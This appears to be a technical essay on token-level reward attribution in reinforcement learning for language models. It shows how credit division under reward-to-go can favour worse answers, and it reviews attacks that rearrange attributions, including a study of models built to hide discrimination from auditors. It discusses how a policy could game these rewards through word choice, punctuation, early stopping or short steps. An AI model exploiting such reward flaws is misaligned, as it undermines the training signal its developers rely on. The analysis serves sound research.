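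Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that even a poor redistribution ensures correct learning, because the best policies stay the same. That conclusion does not follow for an algorithm such as PPO, which trains each action on only part of the total score.

### How reward-to-go favors tokens that draw credit

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each sampled token in proportion to some measure of how well things went. With the total score R as that measure, the expected update for the token a_t at position t is

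E[ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × R ],

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gives to the token and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. This is the correct direction for raising the expected score. Most algorithms replace the total with the reward-to-go, which leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual reason: an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so it makes no sense to credit the action with them.

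Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, derives this step from the fact that the average of ∇ log π over the policy's possible choices is zero, because their probabilities add up to one. A reward that is the same for every choice of a_t therefore contributes nothing to the expected update, and the algorithm can drop it. In ordinary problems, earlier rewards meet this condition because each depends only on what had happened by the time it was given. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (2020) explicitly assumes that rewards depend on the past and not on the future.

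Attribution of a finished answer violates that assumption. If all of the score follows the credit shares, the reward-to-go at position t is

G_t = R × [1 − (c₁ + … + c_{t−1})].

The choice of a_t affects both R and the shares of earlier tokens, so dropping the earlier rewards changes the expected update. When the score is positive, a token can raise its reward-to-go either by improving the answer or by reducing the shares of earlier tokens.

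A two-token answer shows that a token's share of the credit can matter more than the quality of the answer. The derivation is original and the numbers are invented; none of the three papers with invariance proofs covers such a case. The first token is always the same, and the policy chooses either A or B as the second. If it chooses A, the answer scores 1.0 and the second token receives 30 percent of the credit. If it chooses B, the answer scores 0.8 and the second token receives 90 percent.

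| | Closing token A | Closing token B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the answer | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reward of the opening token | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Reward-to-go at the closing token | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Advantage from the whole score | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Advantage from the reward-to-go | −0.21 | +0.21 |

The advantages are calculated for a policy that currently chooses A and B equally often, with an accurate baseline. Training on the whole score makes A more likely, while training on the reward-to-go makes B more likely, even though B gives the worse answer. A better value function would not help, because it would subtract the same 0.51 from both options. As the policy chooses B more often, the average reward-to-go at the closing token rises from 0.51 to 0.72, while the average score falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

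The invariance claim still holds in this example. A policy that always chooses A earns a total of 1.0, the maximum under both the undivided and the divided reward. But training with reward-to-go moves the policy away from always choosing A, because choosing B reduces the opening token's reward, and the comparison at the closing token leaves out that reduction.

ABC's mixing weight β determines how much of the score is subject to this effect. With part of the score left at the end, the reward-to-go is 1 − 0.70β for A and 0.80 − 0.08β for B, so A's is higher only if β is below about 0.32. In general, the better answer has the higher reward-to-go if its lead in score is larger than β times the extra credit it leaves on earlier tokens. *SCAR* set the corresponding weight to 0.8 in its experiments on sentiment control and instruction following, and to 1.0 for summarization. With the example's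 shares, a weight of 0.8 would give A a reward-to-go of 0.44 and B 0.74.

The reversal also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If a developer subtracts 2 from every score, the answers score −1.0 and −1.2, and with the same shares the reward-to-go is −0.30 for A and −1.08 for B. Training now favors A, even though both sets of scores predict the same human preferences. This happens because assigning more of a negative score to earlier tokens raises the reward-to-go of later ones, whereas assigning them more of a positive score lowers it.

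Because Shapley values can be negative, the reward-to-go can even exceed the score. In the "slow but moving" example, "slow" and "but" together receive −1, so "moving" has a reward-to-go of 4 in an answer that scores 3. If another closing word lowered the score to 2.8 but also lowered the combined value of the two earlier words to −2, its reward-to-go would be 4.8, and training with *SCAR*'s rewards would favor it over "moving".

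Dividing the score can also distort the policy's decision about when to stop writing. In the Canberra answer, which scores 3, the closing ", mate" holds 10 percent of the credit, giving it a reward-to-go of 0.30. If the policy stops after "Canberra" and the end-of-text token receives 2 percent, stopping has a reward-to-go of 0.06. Training on the reward-to-go therefore favors adding the extra words, while training on the whole score would not. With a negative score, the reward-to-go favors stopping early instead. Whether this lengthens real answers depends on how the credit is divided among tokens and how strongly the KL penalty discourages the extra ones.

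GRPO can have the same problem when it uses reward-to-go, as in Grad2Reward. For a group of one answer with A and one with B, Grad2Reward's normalized value is about −1.6 for A and +0.06 for B.

Published work contains parts of this argument. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, use information from later in the sequence, so the resulting reward depends on more than the current state. They treat this mainly as a source of noise and therefore prefer to avoid such methods. In the two-token example, however, the problem is a consistent bias toward B, which more samples would not remove. The closest result, which Forbes and colleagues attribute to Behboudian and others, concerns a variant of potential-based shaping in which the potential also depends on the action. Under this variant, the first action of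 an episode remains optimal, but later actions may not. The two-token example has the same pattern, since the first token's reward-to-go is the full total and the distortion begins with the second token.

### Ways to keep the division without the bias

Training every token on the total of the token rewards removes the bias, but it also removes any reason to divide the score, because every division with the same total would give the same update. The division affects training only when each token's update leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens, and leaving them out is also what causes the bias. A method can keep the benefit of dividing the score without the bias only if later tokens cannot change the rewards of earlier ones.

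RED, the method of Li and colleagues, divides the score without changing what the policy is trained to do, because it scores only the text so far. The reward-to-go at position t is the final score minus the running score just before t. That running score is already fixed when the policy chooses token t, so it works like a baseline. For example, if A and B have final scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the running score after the opening token is 0.5, the reward-to-go is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so A keeps its lead of 0.2. This holds however inaccurately the reward model scores unfinished text, although inaccurate scores can still slow learning.

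*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same idea to whole turns of a conversation. It sets the potential to zero at the start and the end, rewards each turn for raising the potential, and gives the last turn the final reward minus the credit already assigned. If the potential depends only on the conversation so far, later turns cannot reduce the credit given to earlier ones.

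Another approach measures each action against what the policy would otherwise have done. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) computes Shapley values by replacing actions with new draws from the policy, rather than blanking them out, and simulating what follows. The opening token in the example would receive no credit, because the policy always writes it. If A and B are equally likely, A would receive +0.10 and B −0.10 on average.

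They state that training each action on its own credit alone leaves the expected update unchanged, because an outcome with every action redrawn carries no information about the action the policy actually took. That argument covers the total credit, but a direct calculation for a two-token answer gives a weaker result for individual credits. The expected update on the closing token keeps its direction but shrinks to (1 + p)/2 of its original size, where p is the probability of the opening token. This is because half of the orders behind the Shapley value redraw the opening token first, and if the new draw differs, the calculation no longer uses the original closing token. Their experiments use small artificial environments, not language models. With a language model, every simulated alternative would require writing and scoring more text.

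### Discounting and inaccurate value estimates

Token rewards that add up to the original score guarantee the same best policy only without discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-token answer keeps less than 1 percent of its value when discounted back to the first token, so a policy could raise its discounted total by moving credit to earlier tokens. For example, suppose two answers of two tokens each both score 1.0, and γ is 0.9. If the first token receives 70 percent of the credit, the discounted total is 0.97; if it receives 10 percent, the total is 0.91. Reward-to-go creates the opposite pressure. Ng and colleagues avoid the discounting problem by including γ in the shaping formula, but a plain division of the score has no such correction. *SCAR*'s experiments use γ = 1, as do Koo and colleagues, so the problem does not affect their published results.

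PPO can reintroduce something like discounting through its advantage estimate. At each step the usual estimate computes a prediction error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the value function. It then adds up the current and later errors, multiplying each by another factor of γλ for every step into the future, with λ between 0 and 1. The value function is supposed to fill in the part of later rewards that λ removes. If it has learned nothing and always predicts zero, and γ is 1, the advantage is simply the sum of later rewards, each shrunk by λ for every token in between. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later counts for about 0.6 percent. A token then receives a much stronger push if the credit lands on or near it than if the same credit lands at the end of the answer.

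This can happen even with a valid potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem concerns which policies are best, not how fast training finds them, and that a badly chosen potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. It adds that the invariance argument carries over to learned value estimates if the algorithm trains them on the same shaped rewards it uses for its updates. When the score is divided after the answer is finished, the value function is harder to learn, because it must predict from the text so far how later tokens will affect the division. Whenever the policy changes that division, the correct predictions change too, even if the scores stay the same.

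### Sums, signs and centering

In P2T, the gradient method of *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, the rewards for an answer of T tokens add up to (T + ω)R rather than R. If an algorithm summed these rewards, length could matter more than quality. With ω = 0.6, a 200-token answer with a score of 0.5 would earn about 100, while a 100-token answer with a score of 0.9 would earn about 91. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that, in general, bonuses at every step can favor longer episodes, and that shaping theory gives no guarantee for such bonuses.

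P2T avoids this outcome because it adds each token reward, times α, to that token's GRPO advantage instead of summing the rewards. The undivided part of this bonus, αR at every token, has the same expected effect as adding α times the PRM's score to the objective. P2T does not subtract the average from the bonus, which makes no difference in expectation because a constant times ∇ log π averages to zero. It does matter with eight sampled answers. If all eight are equally good and have positive scores, the bonus still pushes up the probability of every sampled token, and the result depends on which answers the policy happened to sample.

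The divided part does introduce a bias, because each token receives its own share of ωR and nothing for its effect on other tokens' shares. In the two-token example, the bonus at the closing token, before multiplication by α, is 1.0 × (1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 1.18 for A and 0.8 × (1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.23 for B. The worse answer again gets the larger bonus, even though every token's reward includes the full score. A's bonus would be larger only if ω were below about 0.48, and the default is 0.6. The difference is small, and the outcome advantage would easily outweigh it if only A led to a correct final answer. If both answers are correct, the outcome advantage is the same for both, so the bonus determines which one training favors.

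DATC, the method of Hu and colleagues, multiplies the advantage of the whole answer by positive weights that average one, which preserves its sign and mean. If two answers have equal scores, both advantages are zero and stay zero whatever the weights. *ARCA* (2026) also multiplies an answer's advantage by weights that are never negative, but its weights add up to one.

If the weights in the two-token example are proportional to the credit shares, they are 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B. GRPO's advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B, so the weighted advantages are +0.6 and −1.8. Training still moves the policy toward A, because GRPO compares the answers before the score is divided.

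Positive weights with a mean of one can still change the expected update, because the weight on a token can depend on which token the policy chose. Hu and colleagues prove that the reweighted update should raise the score by at least as much as GRPO's, but only in a simplified model in which the score is linear and the policy can adjust each position independently. Suppose three closing tokens are equally likely and lead to scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Before normalization, their advantages are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. Weights of 0.5 on the best token and 2 on the middle one would change their advantages to +0.1 and +0.2, so the middle token would gain faster for a while. As the worst token becomes rare, the average score rises above 0.9 and the middle token's advantage turns negative, after which no positive weight can make training favor it.

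## Changing an attribution by changing the text

Training on the reward-to-go can favor a token because it draws credit away from earlier tokens, even when the answer gets worse. When a frozen reward model supplies the attribution, the policy can shift credit this way only through the text it writes. How much it can shift therefore depends on how far the attribution moves when the text changes but the model's output stays roughly the same. Researchers have measured this by attacking explanations, first on images and then on text.

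### Attacks on images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a picture that alter the explanation of a classifier's decision but leave the decision as it was. If x is the picture, δ the change and I the list of importance scores, the attack solves

maximize D(I(x), I(x + δ)), where no pixel changes by more than ε and the predicted class stays the same.

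D measures how much two explanations differ. The scores for each picture add up to one, so they are shares, like the credit shares of tokens. The attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. Increasing the first lowers the importance of the pixels that originally mattered most, increasing the second moves the center of importance across the picture, and increasing the third draws importance into a region the attacker picked.

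"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" describes attacks on simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backward through the network layer by layer. The attacks were tested on 512 photographs that a small network classified correctly. They didn't change the predicted labels and hardly changed the network's confidence. Even when each pixel was just moved up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. Attacks designed to change the scores were far more effective, though integrated gradients resisted them best. In one picture, the attack moved the importance from a truck to the cloud above it, and the network still recognized a trailer truck.

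This is possible because a gradient is a slope, and a slope can change quickly where the height hardly changes. Take the function S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x). At x = 0 its slope is 2. At x = 0.031 the slope is 0, although S has risen only from 0 to 0.031. For a network with many inputs,

change in gradient ≈ Hδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient never moves. In a curved one, many tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues show that for a single layer followed by a nonlinearity, the relative change in the gradient can grow with the number of inputs. In that simple network all the gradients change by the same factor, so the shares would stay the same, and the direction that disturbs the explanation also disturbs the prediction. With more layers the two directions can separate, which lets an attacker move the explanation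 and leave the prediction nearly alone.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that their results do not show that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient gives the correct slope at both pictures, but the network responds very differently at these two nearby points. Likewise, a more faithful attribution method would not by itself prevent reward gaming, because faithful credit shares can still differ greatly between two answers that the reward model scores similarly.

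P2T, Grad2Reward and DATC all take one gradient at the actual text instead of averaging gradients along a path, so they are closer to simple gradients than to the more robust integrated gradients. But a policy cannot slightly change a token's embedding. It has to replace the token with another, which is a much larger change and may well affect the score too.

### Attacks on text classifiers

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi et al., 2022) tests whether replacing whole words has a similar effect. Its attack, TextExplanationFooler (TEF), first blanks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the attribution changes. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 15 synonyms for each and keeps the one that changes the attribution most without changing the predicted class. The attack needs access only to the classifier's outputs and attributions.

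The TEF attack targeted gradients, integrated gradients and attention in six kinds of classifier, on five collections of news articles and reviews. It aimed for a low correlation between the attributions before and after the text was changed, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relationship. TEF lowered the correlation in every combination of attribution method, classifier and collection, and by more than random synonyms did. In a news item about an American air base in Romania, the correlation fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the category "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The attack changed "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania", but it also changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", which a reward model that checks facts ought to detect.

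*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a second attack, TEA, which takes more natural replacements from a language model trained to fill in missing words. TEA changed the one-line film review "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The classifier still labelled the review negative, with its confidence falling from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the attributions before and after the change was −0.05. For the same review, TEF replaced "press" with "newspaper", a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, and lowered the correlation only to 0.6.

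To compare attacks, TEA's designers divide the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

k = max over nearby texts of (distance between the attributions) / (distance between the texts).

A high k means a small edit can rearrange the attribution. For the change to "hit", k is 30, compared with 1.1 for the change to "newspaper". Over the full range of edits, TEA's values were 30 to 50 percent higher than TEF's for most classifiers when sentence similarity was used to measure the distance between texts. This matters for training because a policy is itself a language model and routinely samples alternatives like "press" and "hit".

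These attacks preserve the predicted class, which is a much looser condition than preserving the score. A fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 is a drop of about 1.7 in log-odds, the scale on which a preference-trained reward model compares answers. If two answers differed by that much in reward, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one would be 84 percent. So the example shows that an attribution can change while the predicted class stays negative, but not that it can change while the score stays constant.

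The results for attention bear on ABC, the method of Chan and colleagues, which uses attention from the final layer of the reward model. Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT, changing at most a fifth of the words. Heads in later layers tended to be the least stable. However, Ivankay and colleagues tested the heads separately because they expected the effects to average out over all of them. ABC averages over the heads of its layer, so its shares may be steadier than those of a single head. Across the experiments, attention in transformers was more robust than attention in older networks.

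The largest classifiers in both studies have about 125 million parameters. The reward model in *SCAR*'s instruction-following experiment has 3 billion, and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses PRMs with 7 billion. Any curved function can have an unstable gradient, so the mechanism does not depend on size, but we cannot infer how large the effect is in these larger models from the correlations measured in small classifiers.

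### Scoring text with parts missing

Methods that remove parts of an answer do not rely on gradients, but they have a different weakness, because they ask the model about inputs that nobody would normally write. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and hide the discrimination from an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP. The altered inputs that these tools create look different enough from real data that a simple detector can recognize them. The company's model therefore combines two models:

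e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f uses only a sensitive feature, such as race, and ψ uses a harmless one. Real people receive f's decisions, while the explanation tools mostly measure ψ. Slack and colleagues tried this on records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), statistics on American communities, and German credit applications. The table shows how often the harmless feature displaced the sensitive one when ψ used a single feature, and how often the combined model built to fool SHAP still agreed with f.

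| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with f in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the combined model's decisions always matched f's, but the attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of the real decisions. The SHAP attack also succeeded less often when ψ used two harmless features, working in 67 percent of cases on COMPAS and 71 percent on the community data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. *SCAR*'s Shapley values satisfy a similar requirement, so they may have some of the same protection.

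A policy cannot rebuild a frozen reward model in this way, though attacks that alter a model's weights matter more when the policy computes its own attributions. But the gap that Slack and colleagues exploited exists even without an attacker, because reward models learn only from complete answers. Two reward models can agree on every complete answer and still divide the credit among tokens differently.

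The answer "slow but moving" shows how much this could matter. With the scores assumed earlier, the complete answer gets 3 and the Shapley value of "slow" is −1.5. Now suppose that another reward model also gives the complete answer 3, but gives 0 to any version with a gap because it can't interpret incomplete text. All three words are then equally necessary, so each receives 1. The value of "slow" changes from −1.5 to 1, although both models give the complete answer the same score.

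*SCAR* fills the gaps with empty spaces and lists among its limitations the assumption that a reward model can score partial text. In a side experiment by Slack and colleagues, their attack worked even better when SHAP replaced missing values with zeros instead of typical values from the data, which suggests that the filler matters. Like a zero, a fixed blank makes an altered input easy to tell from a real one. But nobody has built *SCAR*'s reward models to react to blanks in a particular way, so the likely result is unreliable credit that a policy might learn to use, rather than credit that someone arranged in advance.

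RED, the method of Li and colleagues, is less exposed to this problem because later words cannot change its scores for unfinished answers, although those scores can also be wrong.

### Padding and absolute values in P2T

P2T compares each token with padding, but by default it never runs the PRM on padded text. It instead estimates the effect of padding by extrapolating from the gradient at the real answer. Unusual PRM scores on padded text therefore cannot directly distort its rewards, though the formula still depends on the choice of reference token.

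The worst of the four reference tokens tested with P2T, the one that ends a turn in a conversation, led to an accuracy of 50.3 percent. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* reports 50.6 percent when every token in a step gets the PRM's score without attribution, so attribution with that reference token did not improve accuracy. According to the paper, the PRM has learned to associate the end of a turn with a completed response, so inserting that token adds a signal about quality instead of removing information. All zeros and the average of all token representations, which reached 51.4 and 52.5 percent, are artificial inputs that the PRM never saw in training. Padding, the fourth reference token, is a real token that almost never appears inside an answer.

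The version of the paper from October 2026 also computes the shares differently from the softmax described earlier. It uses the size of each estimate I_i and ignores its sign:

w_i = |I_i| / Σ over the tokens j in the same step of |I_j|, r_i = R_s + η w_i R_s,

where R_s is the PRM's score for the step and η is 0.5. Accurate estimates for "slow but moving" have sizes of 1, 1 and 4, as before, so if the review counts as one step, the shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. "Slow" gets the same bonus as "but", even though one harms the review and the other helps it. The paper also tested a version that keeps the signs, which reached 52.6 percent, and suggests that positive and negative terms within a step may be out of balance.

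Ignoring the signs lets the policy earn more reward for a worse token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PRM gives a step 0.80 with a neutral word at some position and 0.75 with another word there. The second word's estimate is then −0.05. If the estimates for the rest of the step have a combined size of 0.05, this harmful word has half the influence and receives 0.75 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.94, while the neutral word receives about 0.80. If both answers are correct, the rest of the reward is the same, and training favors the word that lowers the PRM's score. This only works in a step where few other tokens affect the score, because the harmful word's share would otherwise be small, and the paper reports no such case.

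### Sentence and phrase boundaries

The policy also decides where its sentences end, and some methods divide credit at those boundaries. *SCAR* often divides credit among sentences or phrases, and unusual text could also mislead the parser that finds the phrases.

Suppose an answer consists of a claim followed by a reason, and the reward model gives it 3 when it is complete and 0 when any part is missing. If the claim and the reason are one sentence each, each receives 1.5. If the policy then splits the reason with a full stop where it could have written a comma, the content and the score stay the same, but there are three units instead of two. The table shows how the credit changes, and its last column gives the reward-to-go at the policy's chosen punctuation mark.

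| Division into units | Claim | First half of reason | Second half of reason | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma: two sentences | 1.50 | part of one unit | 1.50 for the whole reason | 1.50 |
| Full stop: Shapley values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Full stop: Owen values, both halves of the reason in one group | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Full stop: Owen values, claim and first half in one group | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

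With plain Shapley values, the full stop raises the reward-to-go from 1.5 to 2 by shifting credit from the claim, which the policy has already written. Training would therefore favor shorter sentences regardless of quality. *SCAR* uses Owen values to save computation. These remove the incentive if both halves of the reason are in the same group, because the group then receives the same total credit as the undivided sentence would. If the grouping joins the first half to the claim instead, the incentive becomes stronger. *SCAR* forms the groups with a heuristic parser, so the wording may also affect the grouping.

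Splitting does not always help. If either half of the reason would be enough for the full score, Shapley values give the claim 2 and each half 0.5, which lowers the reward-to-go to 1. The policy gains from splitting a passage when the score depends on having all the pieces, but loses when one piece could replace another. To exploit this, it would have to learn to tell the two cases apart, unless one were much more common.

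A little evidence suggests that boundaries may matter less in practice. *SCAR* trained one summarization model with tokens as units and another with phrases, and the reward rose similarly in both runs. However, this compares two fixed ways of dividing the text and does not show whether either policy changed its sentences to suit the division.

P2T has a simpler weakness at step boundaries. Its shares add up to one within each step, so the total bonus for a step is ηR_s whether the step has 3 tokens or 300. Suppose that η = 0.5, a line break ends a step, the PRM scores every step at 0.8, and the tokens within a step have equal shares. If the policy writes a line break after the word "So", it closes a two-token step, and the line break receives 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.00. If the policy instead continues with "the" in a 50-token step, that word receives about 0.81. The bonus therefore encourages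 many short steps unless the PRM scores fragments low enough to remove the incentive.

### Credit for a full stop

Attention can assign credit to an odd token even when nobody is trying to change the attribution. In *SCAR*'s example about "disturbing" scenes in a powerful and moving story, ABC assigns a significant part of the credit to the final full stop.

A likely reason is how transformers process text. By the final layer, the representation of a late token already contains information from the words before it, so the model can compute its output from that token without attending to "moving" in that layer. The attention weights there show which positions the model takes information from, but that information may have come from earlier words. *SCAR* similarly objects that much of the processing takes place in the layers below.

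Shapley values still give punctuation some credit. *SCAR*'s division gives the full stop +0.8 out of a total of 9.6, slightly more than the +0.7 for "story". It also gives "sit" −1.8 but "disturbing" only −0.5, although "disturbing" seems the more negative word. One possible explanation is that leaving out a word damages the sentence in ways that have little to do with the word's meaning. Both divisions come from a single example, which *SCAR* chose to show the weakness of a competing method, so we cannot infer from them how much credit punctuation receives on average.

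Credit on the last token is harmless for most of the answer, because the earlier tokens have nearly the whole score ahead of them and train almost as they would with a single score at the end. The credit matters when the policy decides whether to stop, as with the closing ", mate" in the Canberra answer. If a review scores 9.6 with or without a final full stop, and the full stop would hold 40 percent of the credit, writing it has a reward-to-go of at least 3.84. Ending the answer at once, with an end-of-text token that holds 5 percent, has a reward-to-go of 0.48. Favoring the full stop does no damage, because most reviews should end with one, but a second punctuation mark or a stock closing phrase would benefit in the same way if it attracted as much attention.

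### How a policy's search differs from an attacker's

An attacker has to keep the altered text close to the original and the prediction unchanged, but a policy has neither constraint. The KL penalty discourages wording that is improbable under the reference model, yet it allows a completely different answer if that answer is fluent. The policy can also accept a lower score if enough credit shifts to the tokens it has yet to write. Suppose an answer scores 3, the whole score is divided according to the credit shares, and half the credit is on tokens already written, so the reward-to-go is 1.5. If a phrase lowers the earlier tokens' share from 50 to 40 percent, the reward-to-go stays above 1.5 until the score falls below 2.5. Attacks on text classifiers may therefore understate what a policy could gain, because they reject any change that alters the predicted class.

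A policy, however, searches far less efficiently than these attacks. At each step, Ghorbani and colleagues' attack uses gradients to find the small change that will disturb the explanation most. TEF works without gradients, but for a 100-word text it checks 100 attributions to rank the words, then up to 15 more for each word it tries to replace. In P2T's experiments, the policy writes only eight answers to each prompt. They can differ in hundreds of places, so the reward for a useful phrase is mixed with the effects of everything else in the answer.

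Training can reinforce only what the policy samples. If each of P2T's batches holds 256 prompts, a run of 1,000 steps produces about two million answers. A string of odd symbols with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given answer would appear about twice, which is hardly enough to learn from. A choice between "press" and "hit", or between a comma and a full stop, comes up thousands of times. Training is therefore more likely to find exploits that look like ordinary writing habits than the strange inputs an attacker might construct.

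A habit must also work across many prompts, and Ivankay and colleagues' study suggests that some could. They ran TEF on half of their test texts and recorded the most common replacement for each word, such as "decent" for "good" and "whopping" for "great". They then applied this fixed list to the other half without consulting the classifier, and the attributions still changed. Replacements found with one classifier or attribution method also worked better on others than random synonyms did, though not as well as replacements made for the model in question. Habits are even more useful against a frozen reward model, because it does not change in response to them.

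But these attacks succeed if they rearrange the attribution in any way, whereas a policy gains only if credit moves in a particular direction, such as from earlier tokens to later ones. If replacing "good" with "decent" moves credit forward in half the answers and backward by the same amount in the other half, the updates cancel on average, however low the correlation is. Ghorbani and colleagues' targeted attack can move the attribution in a chosen direction in an image, but it designs a separate change for each image. A policy can learn to game attributions from a frozen reward model only if the same choice of words moves credit the same way in most of the answers where it appears. The final full stop could plausibly have such a consistent effect because its position is always the same, whereas the effect of a synonym depends much more on the sentence around it.

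## Attributions read from the policy that is being trained

A policy whose own weights compute the attribution could shift credit either by writing different text or by processing the same text differently. A network can learn the second method if someone trains it to, but whether reinforcement learning would teach it to a policy depends on how the attribution enters the reward.

### The policy's own attention

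Chan and colleagues tested a variant of their method, ABC-D, that takes the credit shares from the policy's attention instead of the reward model's. One version averages the attention over the whole generation, and another, ABC-D2, uses only the attention at the final token. Because the shares refer to the policy's own tokens, the reward model no longer needs the same tokenizer as the policy. Chan and colleagues expected ABC-D to do worse than ABC, because a policy's attention helps it predict the next word and need not reflect what determines the reward model's score. They hoped it would at least give more credit to important words than to prepositions and filler.

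GPT-2, a small language model, was trained to write favorable film reviews, with ten runs per method. Both versions of ABC-D earned about as much reward as training with a single final score, and their results varied less between runs. Both also did slightly better than spreading the score evenly over all tokens, but the results overlapped a lot, so the policy's attention seems to have added little information about which words mattered.

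As with ABC, the token rewards add up to the score, but a later word can still raise its reward-to-go by drawing attention away from earlier words.

### Reweighting a verified result

Other methods start from a program that checks the final answer and use the policy's internals only to decide how strongly the result affects each token. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) does this with the policy's own probabilities. Its method, CSCR, recomputes the probability of each token in a finished answer under two extra prompts. One prompt states that the solution is correct and praises it lavishly, and the other states that it is wrong and condemns it. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of the two absolute changes in its log-probability.

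If these changes carried information about correctness, praise and condemnation should push a token's probability in opposite directions. In 400 answers to mathematics problems, however, 91 to 96 percent of the tokens that reacted to both prompts moved in the same direction. The most sensitive tokens were mainly words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", while numbers and operators hardly reacted. CSCR therefore gives sensitive tokens slightly less credit:

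w = 1 if s < 0.05, and otherwise w = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − exp(−10 (s − 0.05))).

A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. The method then rescales the weights to average one over the answer and multiplies GRPO's advantage by them. The policy can gain little by manipulating the weights, because no token can receive more than 1.25 times the credit of another in the same answer, and the checker alone determines whether that credit is positive or negative. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with CSCR scored 43.6 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 36.7 percent with GRPO.

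Two of their ablations went badly wrong. In one, they gave the model the correct answer and measured how each token's probability changed. Where the change was large, its direction, rather than the checker's verdict, set the sign of the advantage. This reversed the sign for only 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, but within about 30 updates the reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero and the policy filled its answers with repetitions of words such as "the" and "but". Those words had mostly become more probable when the model was given the correct answer, so training reinforced them whether or not the policy's answer was right. This shows how quickly a signal based on the policy's own probabilities can dominate training, although it wasn't reward hacking, since the policy lost reward.

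The second ablation kept the checker's sign but reduced the weights of sensitive tokens much further, to as little as one half or almost zero before rescaling. Training collapsed again. He and colleagues suggest that words like "But" carry little content yet are needed to hold a long argument together. Positive weights that average one therefore don't guarantee stable training, even if the policy cannot profit from changing them.

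*GRIT* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026) also reweights a verified result, using a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Such a model can misread a chart and still reach the right answer. In a sample of 150 correct answers that required several steps of reasoning about text in images, 35.3 percent contained a misreading. At misread tokens, the model's attention to the image tended to be lower in total (lower attention mass) and more spread out (higher entropy). To measure both, GRIT selects 5 of the model's 784 attention heads, favoring heads whose attention falls on different parts of the image for different tokens.

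When an answer is correct, GRIT leaves some of its tokens out of the update. It takes the half of the tokens with the lowest mass and, from these, drops the half with the highest entropy. Punctuation, operators and formatting tags are exempt. The mask can only remove a token's contribution to the update, not add one. On the group's own benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.7 to 74.9 percent with this mask but fell to 62.4 percent with a random one, so the attention pattern identified tokens worth leaving out.

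### Paying for an attention pattern

GRIT has a second component, which pays for attention directly. For each answer it computes

a = log(mean attention mass) − log(mean attention entropy)

and compares a with the other answers to the same prompt, giving a normalized score z. A correct answer then earns an extra reward of σ(z), between 0 and 1, on top of 1 point for correctness and 1 for formatting. An incorrect answer earns no extra reward. Cho and colleagues add this condition so that good attention cannot make up for a wrong answer, and it succeeds in that: a correct answer always scores higher than an incorrect one.

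Among correct answers, however, the attention reward can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are correct and well formatted, half with z = 1 and half with z = −1. Without the attention reward, their scores are equal and GRPO makes no update. With it, the scores are 2.73 and 2.27. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.23, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong. If 2 of the 16 answers are wrong and the rest split evenly between the same two values of z, the mean is 2.31, so training discourages the correct answers that score 2.27. GRIT also omits the KL penalty, which would limit how far the attention reward can move the policy.

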